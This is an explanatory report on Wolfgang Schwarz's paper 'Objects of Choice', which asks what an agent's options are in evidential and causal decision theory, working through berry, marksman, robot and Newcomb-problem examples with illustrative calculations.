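# Schwarz's "Objects of Choice": what the options are in decision theory and Newcomb's problem

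## Why acts alone cannot serve as options

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. In the standard Bayesian version, whose two main forms come from Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey, the agent has credences (degrees of belief, from 0 to 1) and utilities (measures of how much it wants each possible outcome). The expected utility of an alternative is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and a rational agent picks the alternative with the highest expected utility.

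Applying this rule requires a list of alternatives, which textbook problems supply. In *Objects of Choice* (2020), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks where the list comes from. Even if we knew all of a rational agent's credences and utilities, we could not predict what the agent would do without also knowing its options, the alternatives whose expected utility it should compare. Schwarz grants that a mathematician who studies decision tables in the abstract can ignore the question. It becomes important once the theory is used to model agents, whether to explain what people choose, to prescribe what they ought to choose, or to define what it is to have certain beliefs and desires.

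"Objects of Choice" appeared in the journal *Mind*. Schwarz announced its publication in a 2020 blog post, *Newly published*, and Schwarz's list of publications gives the printed version as volume 130 (2021), pages 165–197.

### Two formulas and Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities should do the weighting. Evidential decision theory (EDT), which Jeffrey developed, uses the agent's credence in an outcome conditional on the option:

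EU(X) = Σ U(O) · Cr(O / X)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O. U(O) is the utility of an outcome, and Cr(O / X) is the agent's credence in O given that it chooses X. Causal decision theory (CDT) changes one symbol:

EU(X) = Σ U(O) · Cr(O \ X)

The backslash stands for a subjunctive supposition. Cr(O \ X) is the agent's credence in O on the supposition that it *were* to choose X, holding fixed everything the choice cannot affect.

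The formulas agree for most choices. The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case where they don't. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor that is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would one-box.

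Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* uses pounds and an agent who is 95% confident in the predictor. The figures here instead apply the chapter's method to dollars and 99% confidence, with utility equal to money. Under EDT, one-boxing has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing has 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000, so EDT favours one-boxing.

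Under CDT, the predictor's reliability doesn't affect which act is better. Yesterday's prediction has already settled what is in the opaque box, so the agent's credence that it holds the million, call it *p*, is the same on either supposition. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p* and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is. Philosophers have disagreed about the case for more than fifty years.

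In both calculations, the options were "take one box" and "take both boxes", but no argument was given for describing the choice that way. *Objects of Choice* does not work out a verdict on Newcomb's problem, but its question about what the options are applies there too. Schwarz starts with a more everyday example.

### The act and its description

You come across a shrub on a Sunday afternoon and decide to try one of its berries. The berry is a blueberry, but as far as you can tell it may be a poisonous tutsan. As Schwarz uses the word "act", your eating a berry, your eating a blueberry and your eating a berry on a Sunday are the same act under three descriptions. An act has all its features, whether or not you know about them.

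The expected utility of what you did depends on how the act is described. The paper gives no numbers, but suppose you are 70% confident that the berry is a tutsan, and that eating a blueberry is worth 1 to you, eating a tutsan −10 and walking on 0. Described as "eating a berry from this shrub", the act has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−10) = −6.7, so you should walk on. Described as "eating a blueberry", it has an expected utility of 1, because eating a blueberry is not eating a tutsan. The second description leaves out the possibility of poisoning, and so implies that you are rationally required to eat something you think is probably poisonous. Evidential and causal decision theory both have this problem, because the credence in poisoning is about zero whether you condition on eating a blueberry or suppose it subjunctively.

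So you have to evaluate the act under a description that leaves open what you are unsure of, not the act with all its features. Savage did this by treating options as functions from states of the world to outcomes. The berry option, for example, maps blueberry states to a pleasant snack and tutsan states to poisoning. Jeffrey treated options as propositions, which an agent chooses by making them true. Schwarz works in Jeffrey's framework, partly because acts, states and outcomes then all have probabilities, and a theory needs the links between those probabilities to deal with Newcomb's problem. He uses "proposition" for anything to which the agent's probability function assigns a probability.

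The propositions that serve as options must describe things the agent can do, but "can" has several meanings. In one sense, a pianist can play the piano even with no piano in the room. Schwarz isolates the relevant sense by comparing a fall from a helicopter with a fork in a hiking trail. The falling person will hit the ground whatever they think or want, while the hiker's turn depends on the hiker's beliefs and desires. This dependence is not quite enough, because a change in your mental state could make you believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, yet you can't adopt that belief at will. Schwarz therefore adds an intermediate step, in which beliefs and desires cause a decision and the decision causes the act. He calls a decision *available* if the agent would reach it under some possible variation of the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent can do something, in the relevant sense,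 if at least one available decision would result in the agent's doing it.

This sense of "can" is compatible with determinism and applies to robots as well as people. It is a little vague, as Schwarz admits. For example, it is unclear whether wanting to touch the spider on the wall counts as a "possible variation" of the desires of someone with severe arachnophobia. More important for what comes later, it requires no know-how. If some available decision would make you do something, you can do it, even if you have no idea which decision that is.

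### Ability, Cover and Maximality

With this notion of "can" Schwarz lays down three conditions that tie options to acts.

Ability is the requirement that a proposition is an option only if the agent can make it true. Without this requirement, the decision table for the hiker at the fork could include a third row, "lift off into the sky". That row might well have the highest expected utility, and the hiker would then count as irrational for staying on the ground.

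The converse condition, Cover, requires that for anything the agent can make true, there is some option such that, if the agent chose it, that thing would be true. If the agent can turn right, a decision table with a row for turning left but none for turning right fails this condition.

Maximality requires that no option entail another. If raising your left hand and raising your right hand are both options, raising a hand should not be counted as a third, since each of them entails it.

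Under these conditions, each decision available to the agent corresponds to a tiny region in the space of possibilities, defined by everything that would be true if the agent made that decision. These regions are the agent's *objective* options. The options used to calculate expected utility are the same regions, widened to cover what the agent is unsure about but not so far that they overlap. Schwarz claims only that the conditions are intuitive and fit together well, not that he has proved them.

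It is hard to decide how broadly to describe an option. "Eating a blueberry" is too narrow, but "eating something" is too broad, since it also covers eating the cracker in your bag. A description can be too broad even if it meets all three conditions. For example, you might be rewarded for closing your eyes unintentionally and punished for closing them intentionally. You can't make yourself close them unintentionally, so you sensibly keep them open. But if you did close them, it would most likely be by accident, so "closing my eyes" has a high expected utility under both theories. Counting it as an option would therefore make your sensible choice look like a mistake.

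### Lewis's definition and a failed repair

David Lewis's 1981 paper on causal decision theory defines an agent's options as a partition, a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. The agent can make any of these propositions true at will, but cannot make anything more specific true at will.

Schwarz criticized this definition in a 2014 blog post, *What are our options?*, six years before the paper came out. He takes the proposition "I raise my hand" and adds a fact he has no control over, that Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon. He can make the conjunction "I raise my hand and Caesar crossed the Rubicon" true by raising his hand and false by keeping it down. The conjunction is more specific than "I raise my hand", so "I raise my hand" is not an option by Lewis's definition. Every option would have to entail that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, so the options would leave out all the possibilities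 in which he did not.

Schwarz rejects the possible reply that nobody can "make true" a conjunction without influencing both halves. He argues that "I raise my hand" is itself equivalent to the conjunction of "I have a hand" and "if I have a hand, I raise it", and his choice doesn't influence whether he has a hand. He thinks the definition fails because it ignores what the agent knows. If he were certain that Caesar crossed, it would do no harm for every option to entail the crossing. But if he is unsure, and raising his hand on a quiz show means betting on the crossing, an option that entails the crossing makes the bet look like a sure win.

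His repair was to rule out any option that entails a truth the agent can neither change nor be certain of. Options are then "maximally specific open propositions", where an open proposition is one that the agent can make true at will and that entails no such truth.

The repair did not last. In *What are our options? (again)*, from 2017, Schwarz considers Bob, who faces a button that he suspects, correctly, is a light switch. There are four possibilities:

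| | The button is a light switch | The button is not a light switch |
|---|---|---|
| Bob presses | A1 | A2 |
| Bob does not press | A3 | A4 |

Bob's options should be pressing the button (A1 or A2) and not pressing it (A3 or A4), but Lewis's definition does not give this result. Bob can make A1 true, and he can make A3 true, but he cannot make the button anything other than a light switch, so no option covers A2 or A4. Schwarz concludes that in many situations, including this one, nothing qualifies as an option under Lewis's definition.

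Schwarz also withdraws his own repair as too weak. He can find nothing in his 2014 rule to exclude the curious proposition that Bob presses the button if and only if it is a light switch (A1 or A4). If there is a prize for pressing all and only the light switches, Bob may well intend to make this proposition true, and succeed. The post offers no replacement for the rule.

A check of the four cells, which is not in the post, points to a different fault. The curious proposition does entail an uncertain truth that Bob cannot alter, namely that A2 is false, so the rule excludes it after all. But plain pressing entails that A4 is false, which is also uncertain for Bob and true whatever he does, so the rule excludes pressing too. It excludes not pressing for the same kind of reason. The Caesar case shows the general pattern. "I raise my hand" entails "I raise my hand or Caesar crossed the Rubicon",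 which is true whatever I do because Caesar did cross it. The repair fails on either diagnosis, but it looks too strong, since it excludes the very options Schwarz wanted to keep.

### Two kinds of certainty

The 2014 post also mentioned two rival constraints, which Schwarz passed over because he thought his own was safer. *Objects of Choice* replaces his constraint with those two and names them.

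Modal Certainty is the condition that a proposition is an option only if the agent is certain (has credence 1) that she can make it true. Jordan Howard Sobel is its most prominent defender in print. In the first berry case, the condition excludes eating a blueberry from your options, since you are not certain that you can eat one from this shrub. The usual motive for the condition is that decision theory should advise agents from their own point of view. Schwarz doubts that this justifies requiring certainty. An agent's beliefs and desires are surely part of her point of view even though she need not be certain what they are, and the same may be true of her options.

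Deliberational Certainty is better supported. On this principle, a proposition is an option only if the agent could rationally become certain of it just by making a decision. Elizabeth Anscombe observed that someone who decides to raise an arm seems to know, without looking, that the arm will go up. In Brian Skyrms's models of deliberation, and in standard models in artificial intelligence, choosing an option goes along with becoming certain of it. Schwarz treats this feature of the models as a constraint on options, which rules out any proposition that deliberation alone could not make the agent certain of.

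The two conditions give different results in a second berry case. You have two berries in front of you and know that one is a blueberry and the other a tutsan, but not which is which. In Schwarz's sense you can eat the blueberry, and you may be certain that you can, because you know that one of the decisions open to you would result in your eating it. Eating the blueberry therefore satisfies Modal Certainty, but it fails Deliberational Certainty because, whatever you decide, you won't know that the berry you picked is the blueberry.

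In a later manuscript, *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz takes a parallel case with higher stakes from Frank Jackson. A physician has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A relieves the complaint. One of drugs B and C cures it and the other kills the patient, but she cannot find out which is which. She knows she can cure the patient. If "curing the patient" were one of her options, it would be the best one, yet she plainly ought to give drug A.

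### The marksman

Having credence 1 in a proposition means that you would stake your life on it for a trivial gain. It is hard to find any description of your berry-eating that you could be that sure of just from having decided on it, since your arm might fail you. Schwarz had discussed this problem in a 2019 blog post, *Objects of revealed preference*, where the choice is between a banana and what may be a wax apple. The description "taking the thing that looks like an apple" allows for the possibility that the apple is wax, but not for the possibility that your arms have just become paralysed. For any weaker description, there is a further possibility in which you can't do even that. In the paper he calls this the evidence problem: both certainty conditions require an agent to be certain of contingent propositions that her evidence does not seem to establish.

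Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman makes the problem harder. The marksman aims at a distant target, adjusting his posture and the direction of his rifle to what he knows about the wind and the weapon. In effect, he selects among thousands of configurations of torque in his joints. Cover requires a separate option for each configuration. Deliberational Certainty then requires thousands of different propositions, any of which he could become certain of just by deciding. It is hard to see what these propositions could be, since he has no thoughts about torques and "I shoot at the target" fits nearly all the configurations equally well. The cover problem is that options must be weak enough to leave open whatever the agent is unsure of, yet strong enough to distinguish each available act from every other.

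Schwarz rejects the suggestion that the marksman makes only one choice, to aim at the target, and that some process below the level of choice works out the rest. He argues that the marksman's goals and information rationally explain the direction of the rifle. The marksman need not think any of this through consciously, because decision theory is not an account of conscious calculation. This reply is more convincing for pointing the rifle towards the target instead of away from it than for the last fraction of a degree, and Schwarz concedes that not every aspect of the movement is voluntary. But the argument does not need thousands of available decisions, only more than the marksman has descriptions he could be certain of. Given the evidence problem, even two might be too many.

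The ability problem arises from the seemingly innocent condition that an agent's options must be things she can really do. Whether she can make a proposition true seems always to depend on facts outside her mind, such as working muscles or an unlocked door, and she may be wrong about them. Her options then depend on facts hidden from her, so the theory no longer advises her from her own point of view. Sobel avoided this problem by stipulating that a rational agent is certain she can do something only if she really can. Schwarz sees no reason to accept the stipulation, especially for agents who must be certain of so many contingent facts about their own abilities. Several philosophers have instead tried to remove the dependence on the body and surroundings by treating decisions or intentions as the options.

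## Decisions, intentions and Schwarz's option propositions

The philosophers Jordan Howard Sobel, Paul Weirich, James Joyce and Brian Hedden have defended versions of the idea that an agent chooses between inner events, such as trying, intending or deciding to do something.

Schwarz explains the attraction with an example about raising his arms. He is fairly sure that he can raise them, but there is a small chance that his muscles have just stopped working, or that he is a brain in a vat and has no arms. "I raise my arms" entails that he is not a brain in a vat. So if raising his arms is an option, its expected utility under both EDT and CDT ignores the possibility that he is a brain in a vat, while the expected utility of keeping them down includes it. Suppose, for illustration, that he gives this possibility a credence of 0.001 and a utility of −1,000, and that nothing else matters to him.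 Raising his arms is then worth 0 and keeping them down is worth −1 or less, so he ought to raise them. But wanting not to be a brain in a vat is no reason to raise your arms. Treating *deciding* to raise them as the option avoids the problem, because a brain in a vat could decide that too.

Weirich gave other reasons for counting decisions as options. We often decide now what to do later, such as where to go on holiday, and the immediate result is an intention, not a movement. Sometimes the decision itself matters. If a choice is making you anxious, it may be sensible to make a decision just so that you can stop worrying.

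### Hedden's argument

The most detailed defence is in Hedden's doctoral thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012). Hedden asks what an agent ought to do in light of her beliefs, even if they are false. He requires that the agent be able to take each of her options, that she believe she can, and that any agent with the same beliefs and desires have the same options.

The last requirement comes from a story about Jane, a hiker who reaches a raging creek and can ford it. Twin Jane has the same beliefs and desires but cannot ford the creek she has reached. If fording were an option only for Jane, Jane ought to ford her creek and Twin Jane ought to go home, although neither can tell which situation she is in.

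Hedden's solution is that an agent's options are the decisions she can make now. More exactly, they are a complete set of mutually exclusive propositions of the form "she now decides to do such-and-such", each of which she can make true.

This meets the requirements only if an agent's beliefs and desires settle what she can decide, and Hedden argues that they do on any attractive theory. On Michael Bratman's theory, for example, you can decide to do anything unless you believe that the decision would be ineffective. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle supports this. Someone offers you a large sum to decide now to drink a mild toxin in an hour, and will pay whether or not you drink it. You know that you would change your mind once you had the money, so it seems you can't decide to drink it. Other theories require you to believe that the decision would work, or allow a deep aversion to block it. On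 all these theories, what you can decide depends only on your mental states.

Hedden's account also handles some awkward cases. Suppose you believe that God punishes people who decide to skip church, but not people who oversleep. "Staying home" may then look attractive for the same reason as "closing my eyes" did, but "deciding to stay home" does not. In another case, a professor would do best to accept an invitation and write the paper, but expects never to write it after accepting, which would be the worst outcome. The professor ought to accept if "accept and write" is an option, but ought to decline if the only options are accepting and declining. Hedden's account allows only one list of options, the decisions the professor can make now, and the best of these is to decline.

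### Schwarz's replies

Schwarz thinks that Hedden and the others are on the right track, but that moving from acts to decisions does not solve the problems he raised for acts. Decisions need a description too, and "the decision that causes me to eat a blueberry" fails for the same reason as "eating a blueberry".

We usually describe a decision by its content, as a decision to do such-and-such. Such descriptions are too coarse for the marksman's choices. When the wind picks up, he adjusts his aim, but "I decide to shoot at the target" describes his choice equally well before and after. "I decide to put exactly these torques on my joints" would distinguish the two choices, but he has no idea which torques he is choosing. Schwarz imagines a prize for deciding on one particular configuration. If that decision were an option under that description, the marksman would be irrational not to win the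 prize, but failing to win it is clearly not irrational.

Even with only two choices, someone who decides to turn left may be unsure exactly what they decided, or whether they decided anything. They may also doubt beforehand that they have the willpower to make the decision.

Finally, what you can decide may depend on things outside your mind. Following Harry Frankfurt, Schwarz imagines a demon who monitors your brain and will strike you down if you are about to decide to turn left. You then can't decide to turn left, whatever you believe. Hedden had already argued that victims of such demons lack a capacity that anyone needs to be subject to the demands of rationality, so there is nothing they ought to decide. Schwarz is inclined to agree that decision theory doesn't apply to these victims. But he points out that if such cases are even possible, what an agent can decide doesn't depend only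 on the agent's mind.

I think the marksman is the most damaging of these cases, because it does not depend on a far-fetched doubt. Someone content with near-certainty could dismiss the demon case and still have no list of decisions fine-grained enough for the marksman's.

### Other accounts since 2012

Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, makes a more radical objection to Hedden. For any agent at any moment, there could be a double in the same mental state who is about to be hit by a bus. Making a decision takes time, so the double can't make one and has no options. If people in the same mental state must have the same options, then nobody ever has any. Koon concludes that we should keep the requirement that agents be able to take their options, and give up the requirement that people in the same mental state have the same options.

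Without that requirement, Koon sees little reason to restrict options to decisions. Koon's options are complete combinations of small movements, which specify what the agent does over the next moment with every muscle and mental faculty under her conscious control. This gives the marksman enough options, but it brings back the problem of the raised arms. A combination that includes moving your arms entails that you have arms, so its expected utility ignores the possibility that you are a brain in a vat. Koon's argument against Hedden is therefore stronger than Koon's alternative.

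Holguín and Lederman's *Trying without fail* (2024) is the best recent defence of inner options. They argue that it is impossible to try to try to do something and fail to try, and that you can try to do what you are certain you can't do, such as push over a brick wall to show how strong it is. Some decision theorists hold that options must be things you can't try and fail to do, and tryings meet this condition. Holguín and Lederman claim only that this condition is an important test, not a decisive one. Their defence does not answer Schwarz's objections, since "trying to hit the target" is as coarse as "deciding to shoot at it". A demon could also prevent you from trying at all, in which case you would not have tried to try either.

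Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, deny that agents need to be certain of their options. Suppose an agent's credence in rain is 0.5, but she is only 50% sure that it is. She can take a bet that pays $2 if her credence is not 0.5 and loses $1 if it is. The bet's expected value is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50, but she will lose it because her credence is in fact 0.5. Isaacs and Levinstein think she should use her credences *conditional on* her actual credences, utilities and available acts, and so refuse the bet. Their rule seems to imply that Jane ought to ford the creek if she can, however much she doubts that she can. Hedden's account was meant to avoid this result. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that no theory can fully guide agents who don't know their own minds. They also say that it is far from clear how to define an "available act", so Schwarz's question remains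 open.

*Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract, treats options as mental representations of courses of behaviour that the agent takes to be feasible. This helps explain why someone choosing a restaurant considers only a few of the restaurants in town. But the account describes what people actually deliberate about. It counts a course of behaviour as an option even if the agent is wrong to think it feasible. The marksman also does not have a separate representation for each way of aiming.

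### Jeffrey's gambles

Richard Jeffrey had a different solution, modelled on perception. When you look at a cloudy sky, you don't become certain that it is cloudy. You may not even become certain that it looks cloudy, and "it looks cloudy" leaves out details that affect your beliefs about the weather. Jeffrey therefore let an experience change the probabilities of several propositions without making any of them certain. This approach, called "Jeffrey conditionalization", became a standard part of Bayesian theory.

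Jeffrey treated choice in the same way, though few people remember this proposal. Deciding to eat a berry is a kind of gamble, because you may end up eating a blueberry or a tutsan, or lightning may strike before you can eat anything. On Jeffrey's model, the option is an assignment of probabilities to these possibilities, not a proposition.

Schwarz thinks there is "something deeply right" about this. But the usual definitions of expected utility no longer apply, because they require a proposition to condition on or suppose. The more serious problem is explaining where the probabilities come from.

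Suppose a robot has a command that normally moves it to the left, but a glass wall might block the way or the floor might be slippery. On Jeffrey's model, the robot may have the option "move left with probability 0.8, stay put with probability 0.2". If it learns that the floor is probably slippery, the probabilities in this option might change to 0.5 each. The robot has to work out that sending the command now amounts to taking this new gamble. Its designer could build in a fixed formula based on walls and slippery floors, but then the robot could not learn that the formula was wrong or that something else also affected its movement.

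### Control states and option propositions

Schwarz bases his own model on how engineers design robots. A robot's beliefs and goals select a motor command, an electrical signal. He generalizes this to all agents, so that whenever an agent makes a choice, its beliefs and desires produce a *control state*, X, which may move the body, shift attention or form a plan. The agent need not be conscious of this state or able to describe it.

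For each control state X, Schwarz adds a new element, X\*, to the set of things the agent assigns probabilities to. These *option propositions* are the agent's options. If deliberation selects X\*, the agent becomes certain of X\*, and a reliable mechanism produces X. This causal link is the only sense in which X\* represents X. X\* does not mean "I decide to turn left" or "such-and-such neurons fire".

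Formally, Schwarz combines every ordinary possibility with every option proposition. A robot that distinguishes four states of its surroundings and has three commands can then assign probabilities to twelve combinations. All of them are logically possible. The robot's experience determines how likely each one is, and the usual formulas for expected utility apply to X\*.

Let L be the command for moving left. The paper gives a formula for the robot's chances but no figures for the wall and the floor. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance of a wall and, independently, a 0.2 chance of a slippery floor, which would halve the chance of success. Choosing L\* is no evidence about the wall or the floor.

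| Situation | Probability | Chance of moving left given L\* |
|---|---|---|
| No wall, dry floor | 0.72 | 1 |
| No wall, slippery floor | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| Wall | 0.10 | 0 |

The probability of moving left given L\* is 0.72 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.81. If the robot learns that the floor is slippery, the probability falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Suppose that moving left is worth 10, sending the command uses battery power worth 6, and doing nothing is worth 0. L\* is the same option throughout, but its value falls from 8.1 − 6 = 2.1 to 4.5 − 6 = −1.5 when the robot learns about the floor, so the robot should stop sending the command. Jeffrey's gamble remains, as the pair of probabilities 0.81 and 0.19, but we can now explain where those numbers come from.

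The robot can also learn from the results. Suppose it doesn't yet know about the floor, chooses L\* and stays where it is. Because it is certain that it chose L\*, it can treat the failure as evidence about its surroundings. The probability of a wall rises from 0.1 to 0.10/0.19, or about 0.53. If nothing around it changes, a second attempt has only about a 0.24 chance of success. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz suggests that an agent could learn what its commands do by trying them at random early in life.

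### Testing the model

The model meets most of the conditions that Schwarz placed on options. No option proposition entails another, which satisfies Maximality. Each control state has its own option proposition, so there are enough for the marksman, as Cover requires. Because X\* isn't about the outside world, the agent can become certain of it just by choosing it, without evidence, as Deliberational Certainty requires. The model also avoids the problem of the raised arms, because the option proposition that normally leads to raised arms doesn't entail that you have arms. Choosing it therefore doesn't rule out the vat.

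Ability is harder to satisfy. Schwarz partly stipulates it by requiring every option proposition to correspond to a control state. But the demon can make a control state temporarily unavailable without changing what you believe. If you have good reason to turn left, we should expect the demon to strike you down rather than expect you to turn right. Turning left therefore seems to be one of your options even though you can't choose it. Schwarz also imagines a demon who makes you decide to turn right whenever you are about to decide to turn left, and vice versa, so that a rational agent would end up choosing the worse option. He sets such cases aside by restricting decision theory to agents who can bring about every control state among their options.

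This restriction seems too strong. Koon describes someone who can invest some savings, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel would step in only to prevent the jump. The person never considers jumping, and buys the tickets. Koon says, plausibly, that the person ought to have invested. Koon is arguing against Hedden, who later limited his exemption to cases where a demon blocks the option that seems best. Schwarz's restriction has no such limit, so it puts the choice between investing and gambling outside the scope of decision theory.

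In a footnote, Schwarz admits that a merely *suspected* demon may be more worrying. Suppose you slightly prefer to turn left but think there is a 10% chance that a demon will kill you if you are about to decide to do so. This looks like a good reason to turn right. But the demon would kill you before you made the decision, so the probability of being killed given that you decide to turn left is zero. The danger therefore drops out of the calculation, which is the same problem as with the raised arms, now for a decision rather than a movement.

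Schwarz returns to this in *The Mystery of Agency* and says it is unclear what an agent with this suspicion should do. A demon might also prevent the agent from *trying* to choose the option, so it doesn't help to say that the agent should try and allow for failure. He suggests that a robot has little use for doubts about which commands it can choose, so its designer could leave them out. This is reasonable as a point about design, but it doesn't much help someone who does have the suspicion, and in the 10% case it seems fairly clear that they should turn right.

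Part of the problem may have a simpler solution. In the later manuscript, choosing a command can fail to send the signal, for example when the battery is low. We could then treat a demon who intervenes between the choice and the signal like a wall, as one more thing that might go wrong given X\*. The problem would remain only for demons who prevent the choice of X\* itself.

### What the model costs

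An obvious objection is that we can't just invent propositions, especially ones that describe nothing. Schwarz is willing to call them something else, since he needs only objects that have probabilities. He suggests that we could reserve "credence" for the part of the probability function that concerns how the world might be. This answers the objection to the word "proposition", but it makes the model harder to check against human psychology, because we can't identify people's option propositions by asking them. In what he calls the "lazy response", Schwarz also assumes a single step from beliefs and desires to a control state, although human movement seems to involve a hierarchy of control systems.

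Option propositions also pose a difficulty for economists, who often infer people's preferences from their choices. The control state that makes you say "yes" might get you cake on one occasion and mud on another, so a stable preference between option propositions would make no sense. Economists would still need something like Savage's functions from states to outcomes. Schwarz suggests his model could help supply them, since an agent's beliefs about what X\* would lead to in each state determine such a function.

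Decision tables don't have to change much. Schwarz points out that they always simplify, leaving out most of the things an agent could do and most of the ways those acts could go wrong. "Eat a berry from this shrub" is not strictly an option, but it usually works as one. Exactly how you pick the berry rarely matters, and adding the possibility that you are a brain in a vat wouldn't change the advice. If failure is a serious possibility, or if it matters what you intend, the table can list "decide to eat a berry" instead.

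## What the choice of options changes in Newcomb and unstable problems

*Objects of Choice* gives no verdict on Newcomb's problem, but we can work out what Schwarz's option propositions would recommend. Let X\* be the option proposition that normally leads the agent to take one box, and Y\* the one that normally leads her to take both. Suppose that her body always carries out her choice and that the predictor is right 99% of the time. She should then be 99% confident of getting the million given X\* and 1% confident given Y\*. These match her credences given the acts themselves, so EDT still favours one-boxing and CDT still favours two-boxing. The recommendations are also the same if the options are deciding to take one box and deciding to take both.

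This assumes that X\* is still correlated with the prediction, which Schwarz's model does not rule out. If the agent played the game many times and usually found the million after choosing X\*, she would learn that association just as she learned which way her arm moves.

### When the hand slips

The verdict can change if an agent may fail to do what she decides to do. In an example invented for this report, the predictor reads the agent's decision perfectly and puts the million in the opaque box if and only if she decides to one-box. But 10% of the time her hand slips, and she does the opposite of what she decided. She is 99.99% sure that she will decide to one-box.

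If the options are decisions, deciding to one-box is worth $1,000,100 under EDT, because the million is certainly there and she has a one-in-ten chance of slipping and getting another $1,000. Deciding to two-box is worth $900, because the opaque box is empty and she gets the $1,000 unless she slips.

The options could instead be acts. She can end up with both boxes by deciding to one-box and slipping (probability 0.9999 × 0.1 = 0.09999) or by deciding to two-box and not slipping (0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009). The first is over a thousand times as likely, so the probability of the million given that she takes both boxes is about 0.9991. Taking both boxes is therefore worth about $1,000,101, while taking one box is worth about $999,989.

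| Options | One-boxing under EDT | Two-boxing under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | $999,989 | $1,000,101 |
| Decisions | $1,000,100 | $900 |

So EDT favours two-boxing if the options are acts and one-boxing if they are decisions. CDT favours two-boxing either way, by $1,000 for acts and by $800 for decisions, since deciding to two-box raises the chance of the extra $1,000 from 10% to 90%.

The reversal happens because two-boxing is evidence of a slip. The example of closing your eyes has the same fault, since the act looked good there because it would probably be an accident. The agent can't slip on purpose, so the good news that a slip would bring gives her no reason to do anything. An evidentialist should therefore prefer the second row of the table. Option propositions also give the second row's figures, provided the slip comes after the control state that the predictor reads.

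The slip case resembles the "tickle defence" of EDT, which Schwarz describes in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Someone who already feels the desire learns nothing more about the gene by smoking, so under EDT the link to cancer gives them no reason not to smoke. In the slip case, the agent's near-certainty about her decision has the same role as the felt desire, so taking both boxes hardly changes what she believes about the prediction. This reasoning applies only to the act, because the predictor reads the decision itself and no earlier "tickle" makes the decision uninformative.

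The case arises only if the agent is more than about 99.989% sure of deciding to one-box. At 99.9%, the act of one-boxing is worth $999,889 and the act of two-boxing $992,071. If the predictor also foresees slips, one-boxing is the better option on both lists.

With acts as options, the threshold makes EDT's advice depend on what the agent believes she will do. If she starts to follow the advice to two-box, she becomes less sure that she will decide to one-box, and once her confidence drops below the threshold, the advice reverses. So Schwarz's remark in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* that under EDT what you should do doesn't depend on what you believe you will do is false here. It holds if the options are decisions, since her confidence then makes no difference.

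### Choices as interventions

*Objects of Choice* ends with a suggestion that could matter much more. Only the agent's probabilities connect option propositions with the natural world. Schwarz thinks this might explain, or even vindicate, the popular intuition that rational agents must treat their choices as "interventions", exempt from ordinary physical laws, but he leaves the question open.

The term "intervention" comes from work on causal models. Suppose that people who take a certain supplement get a certain disease less often, but only because health-conscious people both take the supplement and exercise. If an experimenter intervenes by paying randomly chosen people to take it, the correlation disappears, because taking it no longer indicates an interest in health. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested in 1994 that evidential and causal decision theorists can use the same formula,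 Jeffrey's, and disagree only about whether an agent's acts are interventions.

If choosing X\* were an intervention, it would be no evidence about yesterday's prediction, so the agent's credence that the opaque box contains the million would be the same given either option. EDT's calculation would then match CDT's, and two-boxing would have the higher expected utility under both theories.

Schwarz's model does not provide this, because it makes option propositions *logically* independent of ordinary propositions, whereas the argument needs them to be *probabilistically* independent. Schwarz says that they should not in general be probabilistically independent, since an agent with no idea what X\* leads to would have no basis for choosing it. One could still demand independence from the past alone. But Schwarz called that requirement "implausible and unmotivated" a year after the paper, in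 *A dutch book against CDT? (EDC, ch.8)*, part of his chapter-by-chapter review of Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. He was agreeing with Ahmed on this point.

The best argument Ahmed finds for the requirement starts from the claim that, while you deliberate, the question of what you will do is the same as the question of what you should do. Evidence about the past often has no bearing on what you should do. For example, a gambling addict's record of giving in is no reason to give in again. The argument concludes that such evidence should have no bearing on what you will do either. Schwarz replies that the two questions differ. At the start of deliberation, your record is good evidence of what you will do, and even at the end the questions differ if you doubt your own rationality. In Newcomb's problem, the hypothesis that the predictor foresaw one-boxing makes it likely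 that you will one-box, without giving you any reason to.

Schwarz's earlier blog posts raise further difficulties. The first, from *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* (2017), is that an agent may have no interventions available. Certain causes might fully determine her choice, and the predictor might make mistakes only because it can't observe all of them. Then nothing breaks the link between those causes and her choice, yet she still has a decision to make, as robots do.

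The second difficulty concerns events that do break the link, such as the slipping hand above or random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles. These are technically interventions, but the agent doesn't control them, so she shouldn't evaluate two-boxing by supposing that one occurs.

Even a true intervention can carry misleading evidence, a point Schwarz credits to Reuben Stern. Suppose an agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses. Under the first, she has a 90% chance of intervening to smoke and, independently, a 90% chance of cancer. Under the second, both chances are 10%. Her credence in cancer is 0.5, but conditional on intervening it rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, although she is certain that intervening has no effect on cancer.

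Stern's own theory, in *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), is a variant of Lewis's CDT designed to fix this by evaluating interventions separately within each causal hypothesis. Schwarz at first thought that the fix made interventions unnecessary, but after talking to Stern he became more pessimistic about using causal models at all. In *IDT again*, he objects that a Newcomb agent's decision can hardly count as an intervention, because she should be confident that the predictor foresaw whatever she decides.

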